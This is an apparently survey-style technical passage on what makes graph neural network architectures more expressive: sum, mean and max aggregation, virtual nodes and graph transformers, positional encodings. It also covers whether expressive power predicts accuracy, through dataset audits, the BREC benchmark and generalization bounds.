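Some architectures rank equally on the biconnectivity tasks but differ when compared by pattern families. Other definitions conflict more sharply, so that architecture A can be provably more expressive than B under one definition, less expressive under another, and incomparable to B under a third. The best-known example concerns how a node combines its neighbors' vectors.

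### Sum, mean and maximum

A node can add up its neighbors' vectors, take their mean, or take the maximum in each coordinate. Xu and colleagues compare the three by the multisets of neighbors that each can separate. Suppose there are two kinds of neighbor, $a$ and $b$, with the codes 1 and 10:

| Neighbors | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a,b$ | 11 | 5.5 | 10 |
| $a,a,b,b$ | 22 | 5.5 | 10 |
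| $a,a,b$ | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| $a,b,b$ | 21 | 7 | 10 |

Only the sum separates $\{\!\{a,b\}\!\}$ from $\{\!\{a,a,b,b\}\!\}$. The mean separates $\{\!\{a,a,b\}\!\}$ from $\{\!\{a,b,b\}\!\}$, but the maximum does not. Changing the codes does not remove these limits, because the mean depends only on the proportions of the elements and the maximum only on which elements occur. A multiset determines its proportions, and the proportions determine which elements occur. With suitable codes, the sum therefore separates every pair of multisets that the mean separates, and the mean separates every pair that the maximum separates, so Xu and colleagues rank sum above mean above maximum.

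Even this ranking depends on the node features. If all nodes have the same feature, every mean and every maximum equals that feature, and neither method distinguishes the path from the star. If each node's feature is its degree, a node can in principle recover the sum by multiplying the mean by its own degree, but it still can't recover the sum from the maximum.

Grohe's 2021 survey repeats that sums are more expressive than means or maxima, at least from its own perspective. The ranking changes in *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum* (Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe, 2023), which requires that, for any chosen error $\varepsilon$, a single network stays within $\varepsilon$ of the target on graphs of every size.

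If features can be arbitrarily large, the three architectures are incomparable. For example, suppose the center of a star has the feature 0, its $k$ leaves all have the feature $c$, a positive whole number, and the target at the center is $c$. One layer with means or maxima computes the target exactly. With sums, the center receives $kc$ and can also count its $k$ neighbors, which is enough information to determine $c$. But recovering $c$ requires dividing $kc$ by $k$, and ReLU networks can't divide.

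The proof takes three steps:

1. ReLU functions are piecewise linear. For any one network with sums, there is therefore a finite list of polynomials in $k$ and $c$ such that the center's output on each star equals one of them.
2. Information about $c$ reaches the center only through $k$ equal messages, which the center adds up. Every term with $c$ therefore also contains $k$, and each polynomial has the form $q(k)+c\,k\,r(k)$.
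3. To follow $c$ as $c$ grows, a polynomial needs $k\,r(k)=1$. Since $k\,r(k)-1$ is $-1$ at $k=0$, it has only finitely many roots. We can choose a $k$ that is not a root for any polynomial on the list. For this $k$ and a large enough $c$, they all miss the target by more than $\varepsilon$.

If features lie between 0 and 1, sums can approximate means. Suppose a node has $n$ neighbors whose features add up to $s$. The node computes $\sigma(10(s-tn))$ for each threshold $t=0,0.1,\dots,0.9$, where $\sigma$ is the truncated ReLU, then adds these terms and multiplies the total by 0.1. A term is 0 if its threshold is at or above the mean and 1 if its threshold is at least 0.1 below the mean, so the result is within 0.1 of the mean for every $n$. With five neighbors and $s=2$, the first four terms are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives 0.4. An error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ thresholds.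 Rosenbluth and colleagues prove that networks with sums can approximate networks with means or maxima in this setting, although the size of their construction grows exponentially with depth.

Means are still useful alongside sums when input features are bounded. Suppose every feature is 1 and a node $u$ has $k$ neighbors, each also connected to the same $c$ further nodes. The target at $u$ is $c$. A sum layer computes the degree of each of the $k$ neighbors, $c+1$, and a mean layer then gives $u$ the same value. Sums alone fail for much the same reason as on the star, because the first layer has turned bounded features into unbounded ones.

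A network with sums can count the leaves of a star at its center, whereas the outputs of a network with means or maxima stay below a fixed bound however many leaves there are. Networks with means and networks with maxima can't always approximate each other either, even when every feature is 0 or 1. Suppose a node has $k$ neighbors with the feature 0 and one more with the feature $b$. The maximum is $b$ for every $k$, so a network with maxima can't approximate $b/(k+1)$. The mean approaches 0 as $k$ grows, even if $b=1$, so a continuous network with means can't approximate $b$.

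To see whether training finds these solutions, Rosenbluth and colleagues trained networks on stars with $k$ and $c$ up to 100 and tested them on values up to 1,000. Networks with means had errors below 0.01 percent of the target. Networks with sums had errors of about 100 percent at $k=500$, even for values of $c$ from the training range, and higher errors at $k=1{,}000$. Always answering 0 would give an error of 100 percent. On the task that needs a sum and then a mean, networks with both had errors of around 10 percent, although an exact solution exists.

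### Yes-or-no answers

Two recent papers study yes-or-no classification of nodes whose labels come from a finite list. Both allow only one network for graphs of all sizes, but they rank mean and max aggregation in opposite orders.

Hauke and Wałęga rank sum aggregation above mean aggregation, and mean above maximum. They let COMBINE be any function, so a node can compute a mean by summing its neighbors' features and dividing by the number of neighbors, which is also a sum. Sums are therefore at least as powerful as means. Means can replace maxima because only finitely many values occur. For example, a node can tell whether any neighbor is red by checking whether the share of red neighbors is above 0. It can also use means to check whether at least half of its neighbors are red, which it can't do with maxima.

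Schönherr and Lutz (2025), in *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation*, rank sum above maximum and maximum above mean when COMBINE is continuous, as it is in most trained networks, and the answer comes from comparing one output with a threshold. One red neighbor among a million gives a mean of 0.000001, which a continuous function maps to almost the same output as 0. The final threshold can still separate the two values, but a middle layer can't turn this small difference into a clear "yes" for the next layer.

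The graphs are directed, and each node receives messages from its out-neighbors, the nodes its edges point to. Max aggregation can compute the property "every out-neighbor has a red out-neighbor", but continuous mean aggregation can't. Continuous mean aggregation can handle "some" or "every", but not formulas that nest one inside the other.

Schönherr and Lutz's ranking also depends on which properties are considered. They consider only those definable in monadic second-order logic, which extends first-order logic with quantifiers over sets of nodes. The property of having more red out-neighbors than blue ones is not definable in this logic. A continuous network with means can compute it, but a network with maxima can't. Without the restriction to this logic, the two kinds of network are therefore incomparable.

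A limit on graph size restores the ranking of Xu and colleagues. If no node has more than 100 neighbors, a single red neighbor makes the mean at least 0.01, so multiplying the mean by 100 and capping the result at 1 detects whether any neighbor is red. Schönherr and Lutz note that a limit on the number of out-neighbors is enough, even if graphs can have any number of nodes. Molecules meet this condition, since an atom forms only a few bonds.

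It is still open whether sums cover means for yes-or-no answers when each layer only applies ReLU to a linear function of the node's own vector and the aggregated one. Hauke and Wałęga conjecture that they don't. Their candidate property first takes, for each neighbor of a node, the fraction of that neighbor's own neighbors with a certain label, and then asks whether the average of these fractions exceeds one half. Two layers with means compute it. (Their proof that means cover maxima in such simple layers uses a step function instead of ReLU, so it doesn't contradict Schönherr and Lutz.)

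One comparison of trained networks gives the same order as Schönherr and Lutz. *When Design Rules Break* (2026) compares versions of GIN that aggregate neighbors' features by sum, maximum or mean, on datasets where a neighbor's label is highly informative about a node's own. The average accuracy was 0.796 with sums, 0.783 with maxima and 0.534 with means. On one dataset, a graph of products that customers buy together, sums reached 0.829, while maxima and means each reached only 0.373.

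Bounding the degree also changes what networks with a global readout can express. An earlier result used specially designed functions to recognize strict linear orders, which no $C_2$ formula defines. Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, show that plain sums and ReLU are enough. A directed graph with $n$ nodes is a strict linear order exactly when it has $n(n-1)/2$ edges and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ walks of two steps. For example, a strict linear order on three nodes has 3 edges and 1 such walk, while a directed three-cycle has 3 edges and 3 such walks. Sums over neighbors count the edges and walks, and repeated readouts supply $n^2$ and $n^3$. If degrees are bounded, the first-order properties that networks with a readout can compute are exactly those definable in graded modal logic with extra quantifiers that count nodes in the whole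 graph, so these networks no longer go beyond $C_2$ on first-order properties.

### Graph transformers and virtual nodes

A *virtual node* is an extra node that shares an edge with every other node. In each layer it combines all the node vectors, usually by summing them, and sends the result back to every node, which amounts to a global readout. A *graph transformer* uses self-attention instead. Each node $i$ computes a weighted average over all nodes,

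$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m}},$$

where $q_i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are linear functions of the node vectors. GraphGPS, or GPS, is a popular design that runs message passing and attention side by side in every layer.

Attention ignores the edges, so transformers usually receive *positional encodings*, precomputed numbers that describe where each node sits in the graph. A common choice is based on the Laplacian, the matrix with the node degrees on its diagonal and $-1$ for every edge. Its eigenvalues and eigenvectors together determine the matrix, and therefore the graph.

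Earlier work proved that transformers with this encoding are universal on graphs of bounded size. *Distinguished in Uniform* (Rosenbluth, Tönshoff and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same holds for message passing with one layer, and even for an ordinary two-layer network, if non-isomorphic graphs always have different encodings. The encoding then already identifies the graph, so the network only has to map each encoding to the right output. By this definition, transformers and networks with virtual nodes are equally expressive.

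The encodings can also differ between two copies of the same graph. For example, $(1,-2,1)$ and $(-1,2,-1)$ are both valid Laplacian eigenvectors of the three-node path, so the same node can receive a different number in each copy.

If one network has to handle graphs of every size, neither architecture is universal, assuming P and NP differ. Both run in polynomial time, so neither can decide whether a graph's nodes can be colored with three colors so that no two neighbors share a color. Adding encodings that can be computed in polynomial time doesn't change this.

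Rosenbluth and colleagues then show that neither architecture can express every function the other can. A network with a virtual node can compute $n^2$, the square of the number of nodes. The virtual node counts the nodes and sends $n$ to each of them, and a sum readout adds up the $n$ copies of $n$. A transformer can't approximate $n^2$ on graphs without edges, because attention takes weighted averages, and a weighted average never exceeds its largest input. The node vectors therefore stay bounded, and their sum grows at most in proportion to $n$.

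For the other direction, the graphs have no edges, $l$ nodes of one type and $lr$ nodes of another. The target is

$$h=l\left(\frac{3+2re^{9}}{1+re^{9}}+r\,\frac{3+2re^{12}}{1+re^{12}}\right).$$

A transformer computes $h$ exactly. Each node takes a weighted average of the values 3 and 2, with weights that depend on its own type, and the readout adds up the results. A virtual node weights all nodes equally and sends the same summary to every node. Its sums and means can produce fractions with powers of $1+r$ in the denominator, but not $1+re^9$. If $r$ is large enough, the error of every virtual-node network grows without limit as $l$ increases.

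Two experiments accompany these theorems. In one, networks learned to predict $n^2$ from graphs with 10 to 50 nodes. The network with a virtual node predicted it almost perfectly for graphs with up to 200 nodes, while GPS's error rose quickly beyond 50. In the other, networks learned to predict $h$ for $l\le10$ and $r\le5$ and were tested on values up to 50. Both networks' errors grew with $l$ and $r$, but the error of the one with a virtual node grew about twice as fast.

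The experiment with $h$ is weak evidence for the theorem, because $h$ is almost the same as a much simpler function. We can rewrite it as

$$h=2l(1+r)+\frac{l}{1+re^9}+\frac{lr}{1+re^{12}}.$$

For $l$ and $r$ between 1 and 50, the last two terms add up to less than 0.01. The first term is twice the number of nodes, which a sum readout computes exactly. The errors in the experiment were on the order of tenths, so they come from training rather than from a limit on what a virtual node can express.

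The result also depends on the kind of attention. Some transformers save time with *linear* attention, which replaces $e^{q_i\cdot k_j}$ with a product $\phi(q_i)\cdot\phi(k_j)$. The sums over $j$ are then the same for every node $i$, so a virtual node can collect them once and send them to all nodes. *On the Connection Between MPNN and Graph Transformer* (2023) uses this to approximate linear attention with a constant number of layers of constant width. Rosenbluth and colleagues note that a network with a virtual node can therefore approximate linear transformers on all graph sizes at once.

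On six benchmark datasets, neither GPS nor the message-passing network GatedGCN with a virtual node was better overall. On image regions from PascalVOC, GatedGCN with a virtual node scored 0.448 and GPS scored 0.444. GPS led by 0.388 to 0.324 on regions from the larger COCO collection, while GatedGCN with a virtual node led by 0.314 to 0.291 on molecules.

### Which component deserves the credit

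GPS with encodings separates graphs that color refinement can't. It differs from plain message passing in both attention and encodings, so this result alone doesn't show which one is responsible.

Without encodings, all twelve nodes in the six-cycle and the two triangles have the same vector. Every weighted average of equal vectors is that vector again, so attention doesn't help distinguish the graphs. The Laplacian's eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 for the six-cycle and 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 for the two triangles, so if every node receives this list as a feature, the graphs differ before the first layer runs.

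De Schouwer and colleagues prove more generally that GPS can separate only graphs that a generalized color refinement separates when it starts from the same encodings. In this test, each node collects the colors of all nodes and whether each one is its neighbor. Without encodings, GPS can separate only graphs that ordinary color refinement separates. Three earlier papers had claimed that their transformers go beyond 1-WL, and De Schouwer and colleagues attribute the gain to the encodings. A sufficiently expressive message-passing network with the same encodings could separate as much.

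However, the encodings account for all of the added expressive power only when it is measured by distinguishing power. If one network has to handle graphs of all sizes, attention adds an ability that a virtual node lacks (the function $h$ is an example), and bounded encodings don't enable a transformer to compute $n^2$.

To measure what each component contributes, we need to test both architectures with and without encodings. The experiment on $n^2$ was uneven because it gave Laplacian encodings to GPS but not to the network with a virtual node. GPS did worse despite the extra information, so the encodings can't explain the virtual node's success.

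*Graph Learning Should Move Beyond Restrictive Views of Spectral and Message-Passing GNNs* proposes treating positional encodings as a separate design choice. Spectral networks and message passing can both use encodings from eigenvectors, so an improvement from these encodings isn't evidence for spectral filters. The same problem arose with resistance distances and cut edges. Müller, Kusuma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Graph Transformers*, point out that transformers depend on encodings for both expressive power and accuracy, which makes it hard to place transformers in the k-WL hierarchy.

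### The verdicts side by side

Each cell below names the stronger member of the pair. "Neither" means that each can do something the other can't, and an empty cell means that no proof is known. The "yes or no" rows for all sizes assume a threshold at the output, except where COMBINE and the output function are unrestricted. The ties between virtual nodes and GPS require encodings that differ for all non-isomorphic graphs.

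| Definition | Sum, mean | Sum, maximum | Mean, maximum | Virtual node, GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating pairs, bounded size | Sum | Sum | Mean | Equal |
| Yes or no, bounded size | Sum | Sum | Mean | Equal |
| Approximating numbers, all sizes, bounded features | Sum | Sum | Neither | Neither |
| Approximating numbers, all sizes, unbounded features | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
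| Yes or no, all sizes, unrestricted functions | Sum | Sum | Mean | |
| Yes or no, all sizes, continuous COMBINE, properties in monadic second-order logic | Sum | Sum | Maximum | |
| Yes or no, all sizes, one linear map and ReLU per layer | | Sum | Neither | |

Claims about expressive power are comparable only if they answer the four questions that fix a definition. For the architectures in the table, the answers have to include any limits on features and degrees, the functions allowed inside a layer, and the encodings that each architecture receives. "Sum is more expressive than mean" specifies none of these. A comparable version is "With features between 0 and 1, ReLU networks with sums can approximate every node function that ReLU networks with means can, using one network for all graph sizes, and the converse fails." This is consistent with the theorem that sum and mean are incomparable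 when features are unbounded.

De Schouwer and colleagues propose a more efficient attention layer in which each node keeps only its $k$ highest scores, and state that it does not reduce transformers' expressive power. They prove that transformers with this layer can approximate every full-attention transformer on a closed and bounded set of inputs with a fixed number of nodes $N$. The proof doesn't establish whether one such transformer can match full attention on graphs of every size.

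## Whether expressive power predicts accuracy

Researchers often justify a more expressive architecture by the hope that it will predict better. But limited expressive power lowers the best possible score on a dataset only if the dataset contains graphs with different labels that the architecture can't distinguish. The six-cycle and the two triangles prove that such pairs exist, but not that they occur in real data. Subramonian and colleagues examined the datasets researchers usually use to compare graph neural networks for such pairs, and *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (Zopf, 2022) does the same.

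### Two audits of standard datasets

Subramonian and colleagues audited nine benchmarks. Six are collections of graphs, such as molecules and social networks, and three are citation networks where the task is to label each node. They grouped the graphs or nodes in each benchmark by isomorphism, then by color after one, two and three rounds of color refinement. If both methods give the same number of groups, color refinement separates everything that isn't isomorphic.

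| Benchmark | Graphs | Different up to isomorphism | Color groups, one round | Color groups, three rounds | Best lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-BINARY | 1,000 | 537 | 537 | 537 | 88.6% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 1,500 | 387 | 387 | 387 | 63.3% |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 2,000 | 1,998 | 1,998 | 1,998 | 100% |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 1,069 | 1,069 | 1,069 | 99.7% |
| PTC_MR | 344 | 328 | 315 | 328 | 99.1% |
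| MUTAG | 188 | 175 | 90 | 171 | 100% |

The lookup table in the last column gives every color group its most common label. No deterministic message-passing network with three layers can score higher on the whole dataset. On the citation networks, the lookup table scores at least 99.97 percent. In MUTAG, three rounds leave a few non-isomorphic graphs in the same group, but graphs in the same group have the same label, so the lookup table still scores 100 percent.

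The ceilings on the two IMDB datasets, which contain small networks of film actors labeled by genre, are low because some isomorphic graphs have different labels. In IMDB-BINARY, 421 graphs have no isomorphic copy. The other 579 form 116 groups of isomorphic graphs, about five to a group, and some groups contain both labels. A lookup table based on isomorphism itself also scores 88.6 percent, so no invariant network can do better, however expressive it is. *Understanding Isomorphism Bias in Graph Data Sets* (2019), which examined 54 datasets, warns that a model can also get a test graph right by recognizing a copy from the training set.

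Zopf's audit covered eleven datasets, and its results match these figures where the two overlap. One round of refinement distinguished all non-isomorphic graphs in eight of the datasets. After three rounds, the accuracy ceiling was at least 97.98 percent on every dataset except the IMDB ones. Some ceilings are high even for models that ignore the edges. On MUTAG, a lookup table based only on the number of atoms in each molecule reaches 86.17 percent.

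Zopf concludes that expressive power doesn't limit message passing in practice and that other factors probably explain the better results of more expressive networks.

### What a lookup table can't tell

Zopf's first conclusion is right if it means that some message-passing network could fit these datasets. But the lookup table is built using every label, so its score doesn't measure accuracy on new graphs. If we replaced the labels in REDDIT-BINARY with coin tosses, there would be nothing to learn, but the table would still get 1,996 of the 2,000 graphs right because they have no copy. The other four form two pairs, and the table would get one graph wrong whenever a pair's labels differed, which would happen half of the time. The expected ceiling would be 99.95 percent.

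Extra expressive power can improve accuracy even when it doesn't separate any more pairs of graphs in the dataset. Suppose large random graphs are labeled by whether they have an unusually high number of triangles. Color refinement almost certainly gives each graph in the dataset its own colors, so the accuracy ceiling is 100 percent. A message-passing network could then fit the training labels by memorizing which colors go with which label, but that wouldn't help on a new graph with new colors. A network that counts triangles could apply the same rule to the new graph.

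Zopf also trained one-layer networks on the datasets to see how closely they could fit them. Comparing the accuracy of GIN with the ceiling shows where the errors come from:

| Dataset | Ceiling | Accuracy of GIN on its training data | Lost to copies with different labels | Lost to network size or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-BINARY | 88.60 | 73.70 | 11.40 | 14.90 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 63.27 | 59.53 | 36.73 | 3.74 |
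| COLLAB | 97.98 | 76.18 | 2.02 | 21.80 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 100.00 | 93.45 | 0.00 | 6.55 |
| PROTEINS | 99.73 | 92.63 | 0.27 | 7.10 |

One round of refinement separates all non-isomorphic graphs in these five datasets, so none of the errors come from limited distinguishing power. The comparison is only approximate, since the one-layer GIN scored 100 percent on MUTAG, above the one-round ceiling of 95.74 percent, which should be impossible if the two experiments used the same inputs and number of rounds.

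Subramonian and colleagues also checked whether trained networks reproduce the colors. For each pair of graphs in a benchmark, they measured the similarity of a trained GIN's outputs and the similarity of the graphs' color counts after four rounds. On all six graph collections except PTC_MR, the similarity of the GIN's outputs better predicted whether two graphs had the same label. Training should produce this result because it uses the labels, unlike color refinement.

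### Pairs that color refinement can't separate

Standard datasets may hardly test distinguishing power, and the older test sets designed to do so have become too easy. Wang and Zhang (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness*, report that most recent networks score close to 100 percent on the ring graphs that Chen and colleagues used and on the logical formulas of Abboud and colleagues. They built BREC, a set of 400 pairs of graphs with 10 to 198 nodes and no node features. Color refinement separates none of the pairs. Sixty are small irregular graphs, 140 are regular graphs, 100 come from comparisons between extensions of message passing, and 100 use the construction of Cai, Fürer and Immerman. Even 4-WL cannot separate the hardest pairs in this last group.

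BREC has no labels and no separate test graphs. The procedure for one pair is:

1. Train a new network on the two graphs, with a loss that pushes their outputs apart.
2. Renumber the nodes of both graphs at random several times and record the difference between the outputs each time.
3. Use a statistical test to decide whether the average difference is too large to be noise.
4. Run the same test on renumbered copies of one graph. If it finds a difference there too, the pair doesn't count as separated.

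The fourth step is necessary because rounding errors can make the outputs for two copies of one graph differ slightly. Wang and Zhang tested 23 methods, some of which are not neural networks:

| Method | Irregular (60) | Regular (140) | Extensions (100) | Cai-Fürer-Immerman (100) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-WL test | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 270 |
| PPGN | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 233 |
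| I²-GNN | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 281 |
| Graphormer | 16 | 12 | 41 | 10 | 79 |

PPGN has the same distinguishing power as 3-WL in theory, but on BREC the trained networks separated 37 fewer pairs of graphs than 3-WL, and the whole difference was in the CFI group. I²-GNN, which marks a node and one of its neighbors, separated the most pairs of any neural network. It separated 50 more regular pairs than 3-WL but 39 fewer CFI pairs, so its overall lead of 11 pairs over 3-WL depends on the mix of graphs in BREC.

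Newer networks have nearly solved the benchmark. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) keeps a vector for every ordered pair of nodes and updates the vector for $(i,k)$ from those for $(i,j)$ and $(j,k)$, for every node $j$. The trained network separated exactly the 270 pairs of graphs that 3-WL separates. Versions with vectors for triples and for groups of four nodes separated 380 and 399 pairs, again the same ones as the matching Weisfeiler-Leman tests. The version for groups of four needs 100 million vectors for a graph with 100 nodes.

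Scores from different papers aren't always comparable, because some researchers skip the training. *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* (2026) used the official procedure but had the resources to run only the first 260 pairs, and a network with a new readout separated 56 of them. *CLEARMIND* (2026) separated 217 pairs without trained weights, using the eigenvalues of a matrix based on resistance between nodes. *Message-passing graph persistence* (2026) uses random weights and counts a pair as separated if any entry of the output differs by more than $10^{-6}$. Yang's untrained network separated 359 pairs, so a high score doesn't require learning.

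We therefore can't tell from a high BREC score how a network will do on real data. Yu and colleagues tested their pair network on five benchmarks in which information has to travel far through the graph. On one, predicting which atoms of a molecule are in contact, it scored 0.614, and the best of the other networks scored 0.359. On another, predicting the functions of peptides, it scored 0.622, slightly above a Graph Convolutional Network (0.593) but below GPS (0.654) and Graph-Mamba (0.674). Its advantage on the contact task may come from already having a vector for each pair of atoms, rather than from separating more graphs.

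### More colors and weaker guarantees

Theorists have also tried to predict a network's accuracy on new graphs from the number of graphs its architecture can separate. The *VC dimension* of a family of yes-or-no classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the family can produce every combination of answers. A family with a high VC dimension can fit almost any labels, so a good fit to the training data is weaker evidence that the chosen classifier has learned a rule.

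*WL meet VC* (2023) proves that, on graphs with at most $n$ nodes, message-passing networks with $L$ layers and unlimited width have a VC dimension equal to the largest number of graphs that can all get different colors from $L$ rounds of color refinement. Any larger set contains two graphs with the same colors, and the network must give both the same answer. If all the colors differ, a wide enough network can fit any assignment of answers to the graphs.

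When all nodes have equal features, one layer of message passing records only the node degrees, so this number equals the number of possible degree lists, which is 11 for graphs with exactly four nodes and 16,016 for those with ten. One-layer message passing can therefore fit any yes-or-no labels on 16,016 suitably chosen ten-node graphs, more than any collection in the two audits contains.

*A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024) proves that the VC dimension is infinite if graphs can have any size, even for networks with one layer and a single parameter. This requires the parameter to have infinitely many possible values. A network with ten 32-bit weights has only $2^{320}$ versions, so it can't produce all $2^{321}$ combinations of answers on 321 graphs. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the number of bits in the weights controls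 the VC dimension when graph size is unlimited.

Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025), in *Rademacher Meets Colors*, use the colors that occur in the training data instead of all possible colors. Suppose we draw $m$ training graphs independently from a distribution, and they fall into $p$ color groups. The network's output $f(G)$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and the loss lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network $f$ in the architecture satisfies

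$$L(f)\ \le\ L_S(f)+2\gamma\sqrt{\frac pm}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $L_S(f)$ is the average loss on the training graphs and $L(f)$ is the expected loss on a new graph.

The middle term measures how well the architecture can fit random labels. Each training graph gets a label of $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The network must give the same output to all graphs in a color group, so it does best by outputting the group's majority label. In a group of $s$ graphs, the majority exceeds the minority by at most $\sqrt s$ on average. These square roots add up to at most $\sqrt{pm}$ over all $p$ groups, and dividing by the number of graphs $m$ gives $\sqrt{p/m}$. For four graphs in two groups of two, the average is exactly 0.5 and the bound is 0.71. If every graph has its own colors, the network can fit the random labels perfectly, and both values are 1.

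Now take the 1,000 graphs of IMDB-BINARY as the training set, so $p=537$. Let the loss be 1 for every wrong answer and fall steadily to 0 as a right answer gets more confident, so that $\gamma=1$. For $\delta=0.05$,

$$2\sqrt{\frac{537}{1000}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2000}}\approx 1.47+0.13=1.60.$$

The bound limits the loss on new graphs to at most 1.60 above the training loss, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. We would need about 254,000 training graphs to bring the gap down to 0.1 with the same 537 groups. In REDDIT-BINARY nearly every graph has its own colors, so the middle term alone is close to 2, and more graphs of this kind wouldn't reduce it.

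Carrasco and colleagues correctly conclude that greater expressive power weakens generalization guarantees, because a stronger test never produces fewer groups. But a larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger error. The bound also barely changes on the audited datasets. For IMDB-BINARY, $p$ is 537 for color refinement and for every stronger test. For MUTAG, the middle term is 1.91 after three rounds of refinement and 1.93 for a test that separates all non-isomorphic graphs. Carrasco and colleagues leave experiments on how well the bound works in practice to future work.

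### Labels that follow the structure

Morris, Frasca and colleagues (2024) observe in *Future Directions in the Theory of Graph Machine Learning* that more expressive networks often generalize better, contrary to the classical prediction. They also observe that networks with exactly the power of color refinement differ in performance, and that the best one varies by task.

In *Graph Representational Learning*, Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that helps explain why such theories predict so little. They replaced a growing share of the labels in three two-class datasets with random ones. The training loss still fell to zero, but the test error rose sharply. The graphs and their colors did not change, so the VC dimension and the number of color groups stayed the same. With fully random labels, the training loss is zero and half of the predictions on new graphs are wrong.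 A bound that uses only the training loss and the capacity of the architecture has the same value for real labels as for random ones, so it can't guarantee an error much below one half for the real labels.

A useful prediction therefore has to involve the labels, for example through the *margin*, the distance between the two classes and the boundary that separates them. Classical theory gives better guarantees for larger margins. *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin* (2024) proves that a more expressive test can shrink the margin. For every $n\ge10$, there are two graphs with $2n$ nodes and a pattern for which adding information about the pattern to color refinement moves the graphs' vectors of color counts closer together, after each vector is scaled to length 1.

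As a simplified example, suppose two graphs with different labels have the counts $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are about 1.41 apart. If we add a new count that is 2 for both graphs and scale the vectors to length 1, they become $(1,0,2)/\sqrt5$ and $(0,1,2)/\sqrt5$, and the distance falls to 0.63. The new count makes the graphs look more alike because it is unrelated to their labels. By contrast, the six-cycle and the two triangles have identical color counts, and adding the number of triangles raises the distance between them from zero.

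Maskey and colleagues use this idea to derive a bound for trained networks. They generalize the tree mover's distance by first adding extra information to each graph, such as the number of cycles through each node, and assume that graphs a small distance apart probably have the same label. Their bound has two main parts. One grows with the network's width, its weights and the largest node degree, and the other grows with the distance from the test graphs to the nearest training graphs. Extra expressive power helps if it captures structure that the labels depend on and the training set covers that structure well. Otherwise it adds capacity and puts new graphs farther from the training graphs.

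In one experiment, the labels depended on the number of cycles in a graph. Message passing with added counts of short cycles, which had intermediate expressive power, had the lowest test error. The most expressive networks fitted the training data but did worse on new graphs.

### Nodes with unique colors

The same problem is worse when the task is to label nodes. In PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 papers, the node features differ so much that every node has its own color after one round. Color refinement can't separate the nodes any further, but a unique color doesn't help us predict the topic of a paper whose label we haven't seen.

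*The Isomorphism Trap* (2026) argues that telling nodes apart by their structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for classifying them, because nodes in different positions may have the same label and nodes in equivalent positions may need different ones. It also argues that once features differ, color refinement no longer measures structure alone. The paper proposes instead to study how features, structure and the task interact.

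This is a convincing argument against separating *all* nodes, but two nodes with different labels still need different outputs. If they occupy equivalent positions, their features have to separate them, and if the features are equal too, every equivariant network gets at least one of them wrong. A perfect score therefore requires separating nodes with different labels, though that isn't enough to label new nodes correctly.

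### Defining expressive power by benchmark results

Partly because expressive power is only weakly linked to accuracy, Subramonian and colleagues propose calling a network expressive for a task if it does well on a benchmark for that task, as described earlier. They suggest that benchmark designers state which abilities the task requires and what others could conclude from a high score. Their example of good practice is CLRS, which tests whether networks can carry out classical algorithms, such as those for finding shortest paths.

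As noted earlier, a low score may come from the training or the data instead of the architecture, and Zopf's results show how large these effects can be. The one-layer GIN classified 73.7 percent of IMDB-BINARY correctly. Of the missing 26.3 points, 11.4 come from copies of the same graph with conflicting labels and 14.9 from the size of the network or its training. An architecture that separates more graphs would recover none of the 11.4 points, and the remaining graphs are already separable. The benchmark definition might still lead us to call the GIN insufficiently expressive for the task. On IMDB-MULTI, no deterministic invariant network can score above 63.3 percent, so a low score there may reflect the benchmark more than the network.

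High scores can also mislead. Subramonian and colleagues describe a benchmark in which the task is to count groups of four mutually connected purple nodes. If every clique in the data has exactly four nodes and the cliques don't overlap, a network that can count only triangles can count the purple triangles and divide by four. It gets every answer right on the benchmark but fails on graphs with a lone purple triangle.

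Benchmarks are useful because practitioners have to train an architecture before they can deploy it, so they care about the combined result. But that result is already called accuracy. If it were also called expressive power, a better optimizer would make an architecture more expressive without changing the set of functions it can compute. BREC tests each network on the pair it trained on, which removes the effect of generalization, but training still affects the score, as PPGN's 37 missing pairs show.

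*Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale* (2026) splits the benchmark score into three. It trains networks on random graphs and tests them on graphs of other sizes, trains and tests them on nearly identical graphs with different labels, and trains them on the random graphs and tests them on the nearly identical ones. The three scores show which kind of change in the data causes a network to fail, but not whether a suitable network exists, since they all come from trained networks. That would also require the lookup ceiling and the accuracy on the training data. If the ceiling is low, the task needs better features, cleaner labels or a more expressive architecture. If the ceiling is high but training accuracy is poor, the problem is probably the network's size or its training. If training accuracy is good but test accuracy is poor, the problem is probably generalization.
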